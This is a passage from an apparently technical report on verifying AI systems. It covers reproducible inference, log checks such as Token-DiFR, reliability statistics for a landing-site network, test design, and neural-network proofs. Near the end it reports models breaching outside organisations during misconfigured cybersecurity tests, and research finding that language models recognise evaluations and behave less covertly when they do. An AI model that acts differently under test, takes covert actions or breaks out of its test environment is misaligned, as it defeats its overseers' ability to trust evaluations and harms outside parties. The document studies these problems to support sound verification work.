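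The survey aircraft is a much easier case, because its network gives one score per site and writes no text. But batching could still change a score. If the software scores twelve candidate sites together in flight and the verifier replays only one, the sums may run in a different order, and a score just above the 0.90 threshold could fall just below it. The log should therefore record which sites the software scored together. Whole-number arithmetic would remove most of the difficulty, since adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order. Many chips that run networks in 8-bit numbers compute the long sums this way, though other steps may still involve rounding.

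### Making outputs repeat exactly

He's remedy is to rewrite the basic calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order, however many requests are in the batch. With this code, which he calls batch-invariant, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Batch-invariant software runs more slowly. In a separate test on a smaller model, the ordinary software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds, while the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. He had made little effort to optimise the code, so faster versions are probably possible. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have since adopted the approach. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's repeatable mode processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second than its normal mode.

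They also found that one user who needs a repeatable answer slows down everyone else in the batch. With eleven ordinary requests, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven had to be repeatable, the whole batch switched to the slower code and the rate fell to 415.

LLM-42, an alternative, lets the model generate text at full speed and checks the result afterwards. Once the model has produced a few dozen tokens, the software runs them through the same model again in a block of fixed size. The fixed size keeps the order of additions the same, so this second pass gives the same result every time. If the two passes agree, the user receives the tokens. Otherwise, the software keeps the tokens before the first difference, uses the second pass's token at that point, discards the rest and continues from there.

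Only requests that require repeatability go through this check. With one such request among eleven, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request required it, the system was faster than SGLang's repeatable mode in seven of eight offline workloads and 6 percent slower in the eighth. It recomputed at most 11 percent of the tokens. However, Gond and colleagues measured its speed on only one model, with eight billion parameters. Each check also briefly pauses all other requests.

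Turning on repeatability for individual requests works better for planned tests than for investigations. A verifier can turn it on for every evaluation question, but nobody knows in advance which ordinary answers will later cause harm, and no one can make an answer repeatable afterward. If a system makes dangerous decisions, the developer should keep the setting on for every decision.

LLM-42 and He's code repeat results only on the same type of GPU. A verifier often has different GPUs from the developer, and a large company may use several types. Cooper and colleagues tested three types of Nvidia GPU with three language models on four sets of questions. With ordinary software and greedy decoding, between 31 and 100 percent of the questions in a set got different answers on at least two of the GPUs.

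An earlier method, LayerCast, does the arithmetic in 32-bit numbers, which makes the rounding errors much smaller. It cut the disagreement to at most 0.51 percent. The new method, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of the additions in the model's largest calculations and avoids the specialised circuits that differ between GPU types. Those calculations gave the same bits on all three GPUs, and the whole system ran 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

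The full answers matched in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and question set. In the twelfth, the response to one question was worded differently because the team had not fixed the order of a calculation, but the final answer was the same. This is strong evidence for small models on one manufacturer's chips. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and each ran on a single GPU. The largest models run across many GPUs, which also have to combine their partial results in a fixed order.

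### Checking within a tolerance

A verifier who can't reproduce an answer exactly can still ask whether the difference is small enough to be rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a way to do this called Token-DiFR. It relies on the way in which most software makes a language model's random choices. The software gives every possible next token a random number, called noise, and adds it to the model's own score:

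noise-adjusted score = model's score + temperature × noise

The token with the highest total wins. A verifier who knows the seed can regenerate the same noise. Token-DiFR then compares the token that should have won with the one in the log, which the provider claims the model produced:

Token-DiFR score = best noise-adjusted score − noise-adjusted score of the claimed token

Suppose a language model is describing a landing site at temperature 1, and the verifier calculates these values for the next word:

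| Word | Model's score | Noise | Noise-adjusted score | Token-DiFR score if the log has this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meadow | 4.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0 |
| field | 4.9 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| lake | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

The verifier expects "meadow". If the log has "field", the score is 5.2 − 5.1 = 0.1, which a small rounding difference could plausibly explain. If it has "lake", the score is 5.2 − 1.2 = 4.0, which is far too large for rounding to explain. Somebody may have used a different model, seed or setting, or edited the text.

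The verifier can run the model over the logged text in one pass to calculate the scores at every position, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again. This also keeps the replay from diverging from the log, because the verifier checks each token using the logged text that came before it.

A single odd token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models. The table shows roughly how much text they needed to detect each deviation reliably.

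| Deviation from what the provider promised | Two models with 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from mixed GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 4-bit numbers, not 16-bit | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| Stored intermediate results in 8-bit numbers | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | Detected |
| Temperature of 1.1, not 1.0 | At most a few thousand tokens | Not reliably detected |
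| A random pick between the top two tokens, 1 percent of the time | Detected (tested on one of the two) | Not reliably detected |

The failures in the last column have the same cause as the loose tolerances in checks of training. A verifier who accepts honest results from several types of GPU has to allow for all their differences, and so can miss a small deviation. When the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to catch even these deviations, which is a good reason to log the hardware used for each answer.

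A simpler measure, which averages how unlikely each logged token is under the model, caught the two deviations that Token-DiFR missed. But it does not use the seed, and a provider who secretly runs a cheaper version of the model can easily fool it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. This trick did not work against Token-DiFR. Since both measures use the same calculation, a verifier might as well compute both.

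The two sides should also agree before the test on which differences count as honest, along with the pass marks. In the tests, a second program for running Qwen3-30B-A3B differed from the first about as much as a version with 8-bit stored results did. Karvonen and colleagues left the second program out of the honest group. Another verifier could reasonably have included it and then missed more real deviations.

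Averages work well for catching a provider who cuts corners on every answer, but they are much weaker for checking a single disputed decision. If a model has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and the noise-adjusted scores are 5.2 and 5.1, a verifier who allows for rounding has to accept either answer. A dishonest operator could choose the more convenient answer whenever the scores were close. Exact replay is worth the loss of speed for such decisions.

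Token-DiFR also requires the weights, the seed and the provider's exact method of choosing tokens. Outsiders can use it on models with public weights, but if the weights are secret, only the provider or an auditor with access can. Cryptographic proofs can avoid this need for access, but they take far more computation.

### Storing the model's internal state

A developer could try to settle such doubts by logging everything that happens inside the model. Take a large language model with 80 layers that passes a list of 8,192 numbers from each layer to the next. At two bytes per number, one such list per layer comes to:

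8,192 × 80 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes per token

Storing the model's internal numbers for a million tokens would take 1.3 terabytes, not counting the other intermediate results within each layer. The text takes only 4 megabytes, at four bytes per token. A verifier who has the weights can recalculate the internal numbers from the text when needed, so storing all of them is rarely worthwhile.

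Karvonen and colleagues suggest keeping a small fingerprint instead, using a method called Activation-DiFR. The provider and the verifier apply the same random projection to reduce a long list of the model's internal values to a few numbers, then compare the results. The method detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. On matching hardware, it detected 8-bit stored results almost perfectly with less than one byte per token, though the hardest combination of GPUs required 30 bytes.

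The fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Someone could cheat by writing any text, running it through the correct model and recording a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the fingerprint with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of tokens.

### Reasons, mistakes and untried inputs

Even the full 1.3 terabytes would not explain a decision, because they would be unlabelled numbers, as hard to interpret as the weights. Many language models also write out their reasoning, which is easy to log but may not describe how the model reached its answer.

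Replay does let a verifier test whether a particular input changed a decision. Suppose the survey aircraft chose a site beside a new house that was missing from its map. The verifier can repeat the decision with a corrected map and everything else unchanged. If the software now picks another site, the missing house affected the original choice. If it picks the same site, correcting the map alone would not have prevented the mistake. Investigators of the Minab strike could do something similar with a corrected database entry, if Maven's logs are complete enough.

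An experiment like this can show which input mattered in one case, but it does not turn the network's behaviour into a rule that people can read, and it cannot show that the decision was right. If the network gives a field of solar panels a score of 0.97, a faithful replay will give it 0.97 again. The match confirms that the score came from the recorded photograph and logic state, but somebody has to look at the field to find out whether the aircraft could have landed there.

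Replay also provides no information about inputs that nobody has tried. Even if the verifier replayed every test approach and all the scores matched to the last digit, the gaps in the tests would remain.

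## Testing behaviour and calculating what the tests support

To say anything about the mission, the verifier must infer a failure rate from a limited number of tests. Statistical methods allow this if the tests meet certain conditions.

### What a clean test supports

The performance claim for the survey aircraft is that its network accepts at most 1 percent of unsafe sites. Suppose the verifier picks n unsafe sites at random from the operating domain and the network correctly rejects them all. If the network's true failure rate is p, it has a chance of 1 − p of rejecting any one site, and a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of rejecting all n. The verifier then asks how high p could be before a clean result became a fluke with only a 5 percent chance:

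(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is very close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Each failure raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim.

| Failures in the test | Trials needed to support a rate below 1 percent | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.1 percent |
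|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,290 |
| 5 | 1,049 | About 10,510 |

Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence, meaning that a network with a failure rate above the limit would do this well at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the network's failure rate is within the limit, because that probability also depends on what the verifier knew beforehand.

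The table shows that the pass mark in the aircraft's contract is weaker than it looks. A network that wrongly accepts five of 500 unsafe sites passes the test with an error rate of exactly 1 percent. But at 95 percent confidence, that result shows only that the true rate is below about 2.1 percent. If the customer needs a true rate below 1 percent, the contract should require 299 trials without a failure, or 1,049 with no more than five.

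Strict tests also reject good systems. A network with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit of 0.1 percent, has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The developer therefore needs either a network with a failure rate far below the limit or a longer test that allows a few failures.

### Frames from the same flight

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next. Video from a test flight breaks this assumption, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same hillside in the same light. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with a formula for the effective number of trials:

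effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of frames per flight, and r is the correlation within a flight. It is 0 if the frames are unrelated and 1 if all the frames from a flight succeed or fail together. Suppose the verifier has 10,000 frames of unsafe ground from 20 flights, with 500 frames from each flight and a correlation of 0.1:

10,000 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.1) = 196

The 10,000 frames carry about as much information as 200 independent ones. If the network rejects every frame, the verifier can claim a failure rate below about 1.5 percent, whereas treating the frames as independent would give 0.03 percent. More frames from the same 20 flights would barely help, because they cannot provide more information than 200 independent frames. If the same number of frames came from 200 flights, they would carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

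The correction is approximate and requires a value for the correlation, but a test without failures gives no direct information about whether failures cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons to expect clustering. One error may corrupt the software's memory and cause more errors, or operating conditions may grow steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather.

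Salako and Zhao calculated how much confidence remains when an assessor has some doubt about independence. In some scenarios, a clean record justified less confidence than a record with a few failures. Isolated failures between long successful runs are evidence that failures don't come in bursts, and a clean record can't provide that evidence.

The log must also count different kinds of failure separately, because their consequences differ. For the survey aircraft, rejecting a good meadow is a nuisance, while accepting a cliff could kill someone. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car that makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. The paper shows that if the log records only "four failures", an assessor who tries to use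 it cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

Some results need investigation before anyone can count them. If a safety pilot takes over during a test descent and lands safely elsewhere, someone has to survey the site the network picked, because the pilot's landing does not show that the site was bad.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation's target for the most dangerous failures is less than one per billion flight hours. By the same formula, a developer would need about 3 billion failure-free hours of testing to support that figure, or 342,000 years for a single aircraft. The target is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 airliners with one such failure per billion hours would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one over 30 years.

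That estimate comes from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). That paper and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) became the standard statement of the problem. Both concern ordinary software, so their arguments apply even to code that a person can read.

Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of about 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a reliable estimate.

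They then considered whether a developer could fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developer would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures appear early and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time. The problem is worse for a neural network, since retraining may change every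 weight. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accordingly counts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they all used the same version of the software.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that the system will run for another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

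If an observer starts without good reasons to trust a system, 1,000 hours without a failure imply a 50 percent chance of another 1,000. For even odds of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer must already have seen a billion. Only good prior reasons to trust the system can justify better odds from the same amount of testing.

### Prior evidence, faster tests and backups

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how an assessor's prior confidence in a system changes the amount of testing needed. Its example is the claim that a self-driving car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, whose US rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The usual calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to support this claim. An assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the car was 100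 times safer than a human driver would need only 69 million, while one who was 10 percent confident would need 476 million.

The difference comes from the starting odds. Confidence of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, and the target of 95 percent means 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds. Starting from 10 percent, or 1 to 9, it has to multiply them by 171. To avoid assuming more than the assessor can justify, Zhao and colleagues consider all the detailed prior beliefs that fit a statement such as "90 percent confident" and use the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

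By the same method, a verifier who was already 90 percent confident that the landing-site network fails at most once in 100,000 unsafe sites would need only about 750 clean trials to support a rate below 0.1 percent, compared with 2,995 without that confidence. But the 90 percent has to come from evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simple safety components that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify conventionally. It would be much harder to justify for the network itself, because nobody has decades of records on similar networks. The method can also require more testing after a failure. After one fatality, the assessor with 90 percent confidence needed 3.9 billion miles to support a claim that required 1.15 billion for an assessor who initially treated all failure rates as equally likely.

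Faster testing helps most with systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test took a tenth of a second, software that receives one input a day could meet their target after 1.3 years of testing. Flight-control software that receives ten inputs a second would still need 1.14 million years. They excluded the slower systems from their paper because engineers do not usually class them as real-time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

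The survey aircraft's landing software is one of these slow systems, because it acts only when the engine fails. Suppose the engine fails once in 10,000 flight hours and every bad choice of site is fatal. To keep fatal errors below one in a billion flight hours, the software must choose badly in fewer than one in 100,000 emergencies. Supporting that claim would take about 300,000 trials without a bad choice. At one minute per simulated descent, 100 computers could run them in about two days.

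This shortcut assumes that emergencies are no harder than the simulated descents. If engines fail more often in dust or icing, which also spoil photographs, the trials have to include dust and icing as often as they occur in real emergencies. The shortcut also assumes that the simulator is realistic. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They wrote that the main doubt was now whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the program that decides which answers are correct.

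A third approach is to add backups. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs and the system follows the majority, the system fails only when at least two programs are wrong on the same run. If their failures are independent, that happens in about 3 runs per trillion. With one run per second, the chance of a failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent.

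In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written by people who never communicate will tend to fail on the same ones. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still find clear evidence that backup versions bring some improvement over a single version. The size of that improvement is hard to prove, because joint failures may be too rare to show up in a century of testing but still common enough to make the system miss its reliability target.

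Two landing-site networks trained on the same morning photographs would probably accept the same steep hillside at noon. A laser scanner that measures slope directly is a better backup than a second network, because shadows do not affect it. The verifier would still have to look for conditions in which both the network and the scanner fail, such as thick dust.

None of these replies gives a general way to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, though together they can help a developer demonstrate higher reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to show extreme reliability that way. Littlewood and Strigini say they did not set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

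Their most practical advice is to design the wider system so that no single program has to be that reliable. UK nuclear guidance at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A developer can support that figure with about 30,000 failure-free trials, and separate protection has to provide any further reliability the system needs. The same arithmetic can guide aircraft design. In their illustrative analysis of landing by camera, Durand and colleagues allowed one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, which is testable. They allowed only one wrong position in 10 million, which would take about 30 million error-free approaches to support.

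### Choosing what to test

A test that measures a failure rate needs sites picked at random, with each kind of site as common as it will be on the mission. Durand and colleagues ask developers to list every operating condition and how often they expect it. The verifier can then draw test cases from that list.

Randomly chosen scenarios are likely to miss rare dangers, so the verifier also needs scenarios chosen to expose failures. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for independent government test teams, warns that components whose workings are hidden may perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. It recommends repeated rounds of testing, extensive simulation, and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the system fail. It also covers automated searches for unusual failures and for the boundaries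 where a system's behaviour changes.

The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten kinds of ground, four seasons, four times of day, three heights, three kinds of weather and three states of the camera lens give 4,320 combinations. Testers often choose a smaller set that includes every *pair* of conditions at least once, which could take as few as 40 tests here. That set would include a quarry in the early morning, but it could miss a failure that occurs only in a quarry in the early morning with a wet lens.

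Results from hand-picked scenarios need weighting before they can say anything about the overall failure rate. Suppose the network wrongly accepts 0.2 percent of unsafe sites under a high sun and 2 percent under a low sun, and the verifier tested equal numbers of both. The raw average is 1.1 percent, which would fail the claim. If only 5 percent of summer flights take place under a low sun, the expected rate is:

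0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.29 percent

In winter, when the share might be 40 percent, the same network would have a rate of 0.92 percent. The National Academies point out that learning theory has traditionally assumed a fixed mix of conditions and fails when the mix changes, as it inevitably does in practice. They propose test collections divided into scenarios, each rated for the harm a failure could do, so that developers can aim for an acceptable risk across a range of mixes. This would cover a change from summer to winter, but not a kind of scene missing from every scenario.

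The final test set has to stay secret, but each use can reveal something about it. If a network fails and the developer learns which photographs it got wrong, the next version can pass without being any better on other photographs. Even if the developer learns only that the network failed, trying again gives it another chance to pass by luck. The two sides can allow for this by agreeing on the number of attempts in advance. With up to five attempts, each on fresh photographs, the verifier could require 99 percent confidence every time. To show a failure rate below 0.1 percent, a network would then need to complete 4,603 trials without a failure in a single attempt. This keeps the total chance of passing a network that doesn't meet that limit at or below 5 percent.

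### Simulators and new conditions

Durand and colleagues want flight tests to validate any simulator that supplies evidence. For the survey aircraft, the verifier could fly 200 real approaches, rebuild each one in the simulator and compare the network's decisions. If the decisions match in all 200, the same formula supports a claim that the network decides differently in the simulator than in flight in fewer than about 1.5 percent of cases. That is much weaker than the limit of one bad choice in 100,000 that the 300,000 simulated descents were meant to support. Simulated trials can still be very good at finding faults, but a large number of them doesn't directly support an equally strong claim about the real aircraft.

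The comparison should include failures as well as successes. If the network rejects every hillside, real and simulated, the verifier learns little about whether simulated shadows cause the same errors as real ones. Approaches close to the acceptance threshold are more informative.

Moving a tested system to a new place also weakens the evidence, even when nobody expects the new place to be more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues considered a self-driving car that had completed its 69 million clean miles in one city and was about to move to another. To make the same claim in the second city, an assessor who was 99 percent sure that it was no more dangerous would need about 19 million more clean miles there, while one who was 80 percent sure would need about 170 million, more than twice the original requirement.

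The second result is surprising because the assessor still has the evidence from the first city. It arises because the assessor starts with strong confidence in the car's safety only in the first city. For the second city, the method assumes the worst case consistent with a 20 percent doubt. The same calculation applies to a new software version in the old city. If the developer of the survey aircraft retrains the network after its tests, the belief that the new version "should be at least as good" may therefore save very little testing, unless someone can support it with more than a hunch.

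### Errors in the tests

A test set can't measure a failure rate smaller than the error rate of its labels. If surveyors mislabelled 0.5 percent of 2,995 test sites, about 15 results will be wrong whatever the network does. Verifiers naturally recheck the photographs on which the network appears to fail, but they should also recheck a random sample of the apparent successes, because a wrong label can hide a failure.

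SWE-bench Verified, a prominent AI test, had much larger errors. It consists of 500 real programming problems, and a program runs tests on each proposed solution to decide whether it works. "Verified" means that human developers had screened the problems. OpenAI audited it in February 2026, and The Decoder describes the results in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and in at least 59.4 percent of them, the tests rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

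That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or about 16 percent of the full set. Faulty tests can lower a model's score by rejecting good solutions, while earlier exposure to the problems can raise it by letting the model rely on memory. The auditors picked problems that models often failed, which made overly strict tests easier to find. Overly lenient tests would be more likely to turn up among problems that models usually pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

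The test environment can also be faulty. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The harm to outsiders matters most, but such a fault also undermines the test results, because the model is not working in the environment the test plan describes.

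An audit trail should cover the test setup as well as the system. It should record the version of the scoring program, the source of each correct answer and the network connections that were open. Before the test starts, the verifier can try to connect to outside networks from inside the test environment. The verifier can also run known good and known bad solutions through the scoring program to check whether it distinguishes between them.

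### Systems that behave differently under test

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in deployment as in the test, an assumption Volkswagen deliberately violated. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and switched on full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had such software.

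Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the cheating, since the cars would have passed every one, and replaying the tests would have confirmed the results.

A network can respond to signs of a test without anybody intending it, as happened with the orange pegs that surveyors left on some of the aircraft's test sites. The remedy, similar to the road test, is for the verifier to use some sites that the developer did not prepare and to remove anything that marks a photograph as part of a test.

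Language models are a harder case, because they can detect many small signs that a conversation is artificial. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use. The best model would rate a record from a test as more test-like than one from real use about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may well do better.

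There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of such actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3 model. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. The researchers therefore could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

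A rough calculation shows how much this could weaken a clean record. Suppose a model passes 2,995 tests but recognises four out of five of them as tests, and would behave well in those however it behaves in real use. Only the other 599 tests provide evidence about real use. They support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.5 percent, whereas the full set seemed to support a limit of 0.1 percent. If the model recognises every test, the record supports no claim about real use.

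The verifier usually doesn't know which tests the model recognised as tests. The model's written reasoning may mention that it could be in a test, but the lack of such a mention is only weak evidence that it didn't recognise one. Tests based on records of real use are harder to distinguish from real use, and logs from limited early service can show whether behaviour changes outside the tests. But for an aircraft or a weapon, even limited service may be too dangerous without some other evidence about how the system will behave.

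## Proving properties of a network and limiting its outputs

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. A clean test record can only bound how often a network fails, whereas a proof shows that it never fails on a defined set of inputs. The proof holds even if the system can recognise a test, because it follows from the weights and not from a sample of behaviour. The difficulty is defining the set of inputs and the required behaviour mathematically.

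### A proof for a network with two units

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the claim is that y always stays below 1.5. A tester could try a million pairs of inputs and never see a y above 1, but most pairs would remain untried.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method of proof, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 = 1. The unit replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 2.

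That result is correct but too weak to prove the claim. It allows for h₁ and h₂ both being 1, which can't happen. For h₁ to be 1, x₁ must be 1 and x₂ must be 0, and then h₂ is 0. A verification program can recover this information by splitting the problem into cases according to which input is larger:

| Case | x₁ − x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ is at least x₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
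| x₁ is less than x₂ | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Every possible pair of inputs falls into one of these cases, so y is never more than 1, which proves the claim.

Each split determines whether a unit passes on its total or outputs zero. Here one comparison settled both units, but each unit may need its own split, so n units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Ten units can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could check one by one.

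Programs can often avoid most of the splits. If x₁ is between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.4, then x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.2. The first unit always passes on its total and the second always outputs zero, so there is nothing to split. This makes small sets of inputs much easier to check than large ones.

Better bounds also help. For any total z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives:

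y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, and the proof needs no split. The best current programs use sloping bounds of this kind and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for a certified aircraft computer. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

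Each network has 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described a program that could prove properties of these networks. The program searches for an input that breaks the property. It lets some units temporarily have impossible values, then repairs them. It splits a unit into cases only after repeated repairs have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

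| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
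| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | Not given |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The property was stricter than necessary, so the search had exposed a validation problem.

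Katz and colleagues also proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast for every problem in this class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A larger network isn't always harder to check, but a developer can't count on getting an answer in time.

These properties cover one piece of advice at a time. To prove that two aircraft never collide, engineers would also need a model of how both aircraft move after each piece of advice.

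### What the programs could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 programs on 3,373 main-track problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182.

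The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to check. Three programs settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and many problems took about two seconds. Better bounds and running the calculations on GPUs both contributed to the improvement since 2017.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 186 of 186 (139 proved, 47 violated) |
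| Remaining life of an aircraft part, from sensor readings | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 (45 proved, 17 violated) |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier, with small changes to its pixels | 138 million | 18 of 18, all proved |
| Two image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers that use mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all violated |

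The 18 properties for VGGNet16, the largest network, allow changes to as few as one or as many as all 150,528 pixel values. A landing-site network of ordinary size is therefore small enough for at least some kinds of proof.

The transformers, which are in the same family of networks as language models, were much harder to verify despite their small size because they contain more kinds of non-linear calculation. The low score on them is partly due to the choice of problems, since the designers had removed those that a simple method could already prove. Even so, 77 problems remained unsolved for two transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and language models have billions.

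Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result is suspect because the problem set's designers had also removed every problem for which they could find a violation, so a faulty program that always answered "proved" would probably have scored just as well. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not reveal faulty verifiers, and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

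### No formula for a safe landing site

For ACAS Xu, "directly ahead" is a range of angles and distances, so a person can write the property in one line. A person can do the same for the aircraft part, for example by requiring that certain vibration readings lead to a short predicted life. But the survey aircraft's network receives brightness values, and no known formula over those values picks out photographs of slopes above 8 degrees. The same hillside produces different brightness values in the morning, at noon and after rain.

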